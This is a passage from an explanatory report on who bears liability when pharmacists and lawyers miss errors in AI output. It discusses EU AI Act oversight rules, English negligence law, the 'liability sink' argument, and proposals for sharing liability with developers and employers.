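Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

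Pharmacies and law firms can't rely on these requirements yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The second date applies to most AI interaction checkers. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. Such software usually needs an outside assessment under the current device rules, which makes an AI version high-risk under the Act. A tool that only rewrites a prescriber's instructions for a label is less likely to count as a medical device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act's direct requirements, so Article 14 in its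 present form may never apply to interaction checkers.

Almost all contract review tools fall outside Article 14. The Act's list includes AI that helps a court research and interpret the facts and the law, but not AI that helps a company's lawyer mark up a supply contract.

Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a modest goal. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that alerts could be wrong, but bad advice still misled them. A regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring test results from real reviewers, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch.

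### Who pays the injured patient or client

A regulator can discipline the pharmacist personally, but an injured patient in England will usually claim compensation from the employer.

In a July 2026 statement on AI, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that professionals can be negligent if they fail to check AI output, or if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have. The taskforce is an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its statements are not law, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that English judges have directly adopted earlier ones.

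Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medical claims. An employer is liable for an employee's negligent use of AI. An NHS trust, which runs hospitals, also owes patients a duty that it can't pass to anyone else, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, considers a claim against the treating organisation far more likely than one against the developer.

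A claimant still has to prove negligence. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have supported what the clinician did, and whether that support has a logical basis. A pharmacist who approved the simvastatin list without looking at the other medicines would have trouble meeting that test. A pharmacist who checked every pair of medicines in a good reference that omitted the interaction would have a much better defence.

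Clyde & Co point out that, with that defence, a patient's claim may fail if the clinician acted reasonably and the AI was wrong. The patient could then turn to the developer, but Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and may not cover software unless it is part of a physical product. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. The patient may therefore bear the loss from an error that nobody could reasonably have caught.

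A law firm's client can sue the firm, which is normally insured. A company that relies on its own legal department has fewer options. In the warehouse software example, the manufacturer would bear £482,000 of its £500,000 loss. It can discipline the lawyer who missed the definition of Charges, but that won't recover much money. It might try to claim against the maker of the AI review tool, whose standard terms probably contain a liability cap as well.

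### The reviewer as a "liability sink"

Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) warned at a trade show on 11 October 2026 that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation is at an early stage (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). A liability sink draws blame away from an AI system and the organisations behind it, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

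In August the PDA (2026) published guidance telling its members that pharmacists remain accountable for decisions influenced by AI. The association includes a trade union and arranges insurance for pharmacists, so it has a direct interest in how far that accountability extends.

The argument comes from earlier work on doctors. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual way of using medical AI reduces the clinician to a "sense check" while leaving them legally accountable. Clinicians bear the consequences of a recommendation without sufficiently understanding or controlling how the system reached it. The paper also argues that they can suffer as "second victims" after a patient is harmed, and that they have less room to consider what the patient wants.

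Madeleine Clare Elish had made a broader version of the argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her examples, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, the nearest human operator took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation. These are accounts of past accidents, so they can't show how often this happens.

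Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because they make a flawed system look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He was writing about governments, but the FDA's exemption is similar. The software is exempt from device regulation partly because a professional can review it, and nobody has to show that the review works.

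Defenders of the present rules argue first that a patient or client needs someone to complain to. A model can't lose a licence, explain itself to a family or pay compensation. Henrietta Hughes, deputy chair of the UK Commission, said patients had told it they wanted "clear accountability if things go wrong" (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). A named professional also has a strong personal reason to read the draft. If responsibility were shared among a vendor, an employer and a reviewer, each might assume another had checked, as the lawyers who signed unread briefs did.

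Their second argument is that professionals already answer for the work of assistants. The High Court's comparison with a trainee is persuasive for invented cases, because the lawyer can look up a citation whoever supplied it, but it is less persuasive for omissions. A supervisor learns over months what a trainee tends to get wrong, and the trainee can say they are unsure about a clause. A model may change with the next update, and it can produce more drafts in a day than a supervisor could read in a month.

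Professional rules on assistants are also less strict than this argument suggests. Under the American model rules, a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to supervise non-lawyers. The lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if they ordered or approved it, or if they were a partner or direct supervisor who knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Treating an AI tool the same way would mean judging the lawyer mainly on the quality of the supervision rather than on whether an error got through.

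### What a reviewer could have found

A fair division of blame depends on whether the reviewer had a realistic chance of catching the error. That chance varies a good deal among the errors described in earlier sections.

| Failure | Could a careful reviewer find it? | Who else controls the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented court decision in a comment | Yes, in minutes | The developer |
| The missing clarithromycin warning | Yes, by checking the medicines independently | The employer, who sets the workload |
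| "Charges" defined as support fees only | Yes, by tracing the definition | The employer, who sets the workload and writes the playbook |
| An interaction with a drug missing from the record | Only if the patient mentions the drug | Whoever keeps the record |
| A dangerous order that a screening model passed | No, the pharmacist never sees it | The employer who chose screening, and the developer |
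| A new model version that misses more problems | Not from a single draft | The developer and the employer |

The first row supports the defenders, because lawyers who file invented cases have skipped a quick check, and there seems little reason to blame the vendor for that. The last two rows support the critics, because no amount of care by the pharmacist on duty would help.

Most of the argument is about the second and third rows. Competent reviewers can miss errors that seem obvious in hindsight, such as the clarithromycin contraindication, which is on the label. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation weren't selected for carelessness, yet they corrected only 25% to 35% of the faulty drafts. If most competent reviewers would miss an error under the same conditions, punishing the one on duty won't prevent the next miss. It could still be reasonable to punish a pharmacist who had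 an hour to spare and didn't look.

Suppose a pharmacy handles 1,500 prescriptions a week, 5% have a problem, and the model misses one problem in 20. The model would miss nearly four problems a week. If pharmacists caught 30% of those, about 137 faulty prescriptions a year would go out under a pharmacist's name, not counting those where the pharmacist wrongly dismissed a correct warning. Most would probably do no harm, but a pharmacist who stays in the job long enough is likely to approve one that does.

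The defenders can draw a good reply from the same sum. Working alone, the junior pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study found 55% of the problems. At that rate, the pharmacy would miss about 1,750 problems a year without the model. If the invented figures are roughly right, AI would greatly reduce the number of errors pharmacists could be blamed for. The complaint about liability sinks is therefore strongest where an employer uses the software to cut staff or speed up the queue, because the pharmacist then takes on risk while the employer keeps the savings.

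### Sharing liability with employers and developers

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the UK Commission's proposal for a "shared-responsibility model", which would give manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff are not left with all the responsibility once a tool is in use. The Commission also wants the health department to work on giving patients access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

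Medical Protection, which defends doctors in negligence and disciplinary cases, welcomed the Commission's view that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. It wants whoever is best able to control a risk to be responsible for it. But its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law.

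Contracts are the quickest route because they need no new law. NHS Resolution advises health organisations to require manufacturers to carry enough insurance and to agree in advance how the organisation would recover money after a claim. DAC Beachcroft note that a contract can also require a stated level of accuracy. A hospital group may be able to insist on such terms, while a single pharmacy will probably have to accept the vendor's. Any accuracy requirement should cover problems the model misses as well as the alerts it raises.

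Legislators can make developers liable even when a small buyer can't. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including software that comes without a device, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive would help a patient injured by a defective interaction checker, but not the manufacturer with the £18,000 cap, because it doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses. Clyde & Co report that in Britain the Law Commission plans to consult on whether the 1987 Act should cover software, and that any change may take some time.

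A developer who is liable for missed drug interactions but not for false alarms has a strong incentive to flag more drug pairs. Pharmacists would then have more warnings to dismiss, and the developer could answer many claims by pointing out that the software had warned them.

There is no agreement yet on how to divide liability. According to Patient Safety Learning, some respondents to the UK Commission's call for evidence wanted liability to rest with the provider that uses the system, and others with the manufacturer. Many called for shared liability that depends on the circumstances. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (Comité de Bioética de España, 2026), a joint opinion by the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian national ethics councils, discusses a "liability sandbox". In regulation, a sandbox is usually a supervised trial under special rules, as in Utah.

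Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both. For a pharmacy or legal department, that could mean testing reviewers at their actual workload on seeded errors before the software goes live. If the test showed that pharmacists given 45 seconds per review caught only 30% of the drug interactions the software had missed, an employer who still adopted it would find it hard to blame a pharmacist for missing one later.
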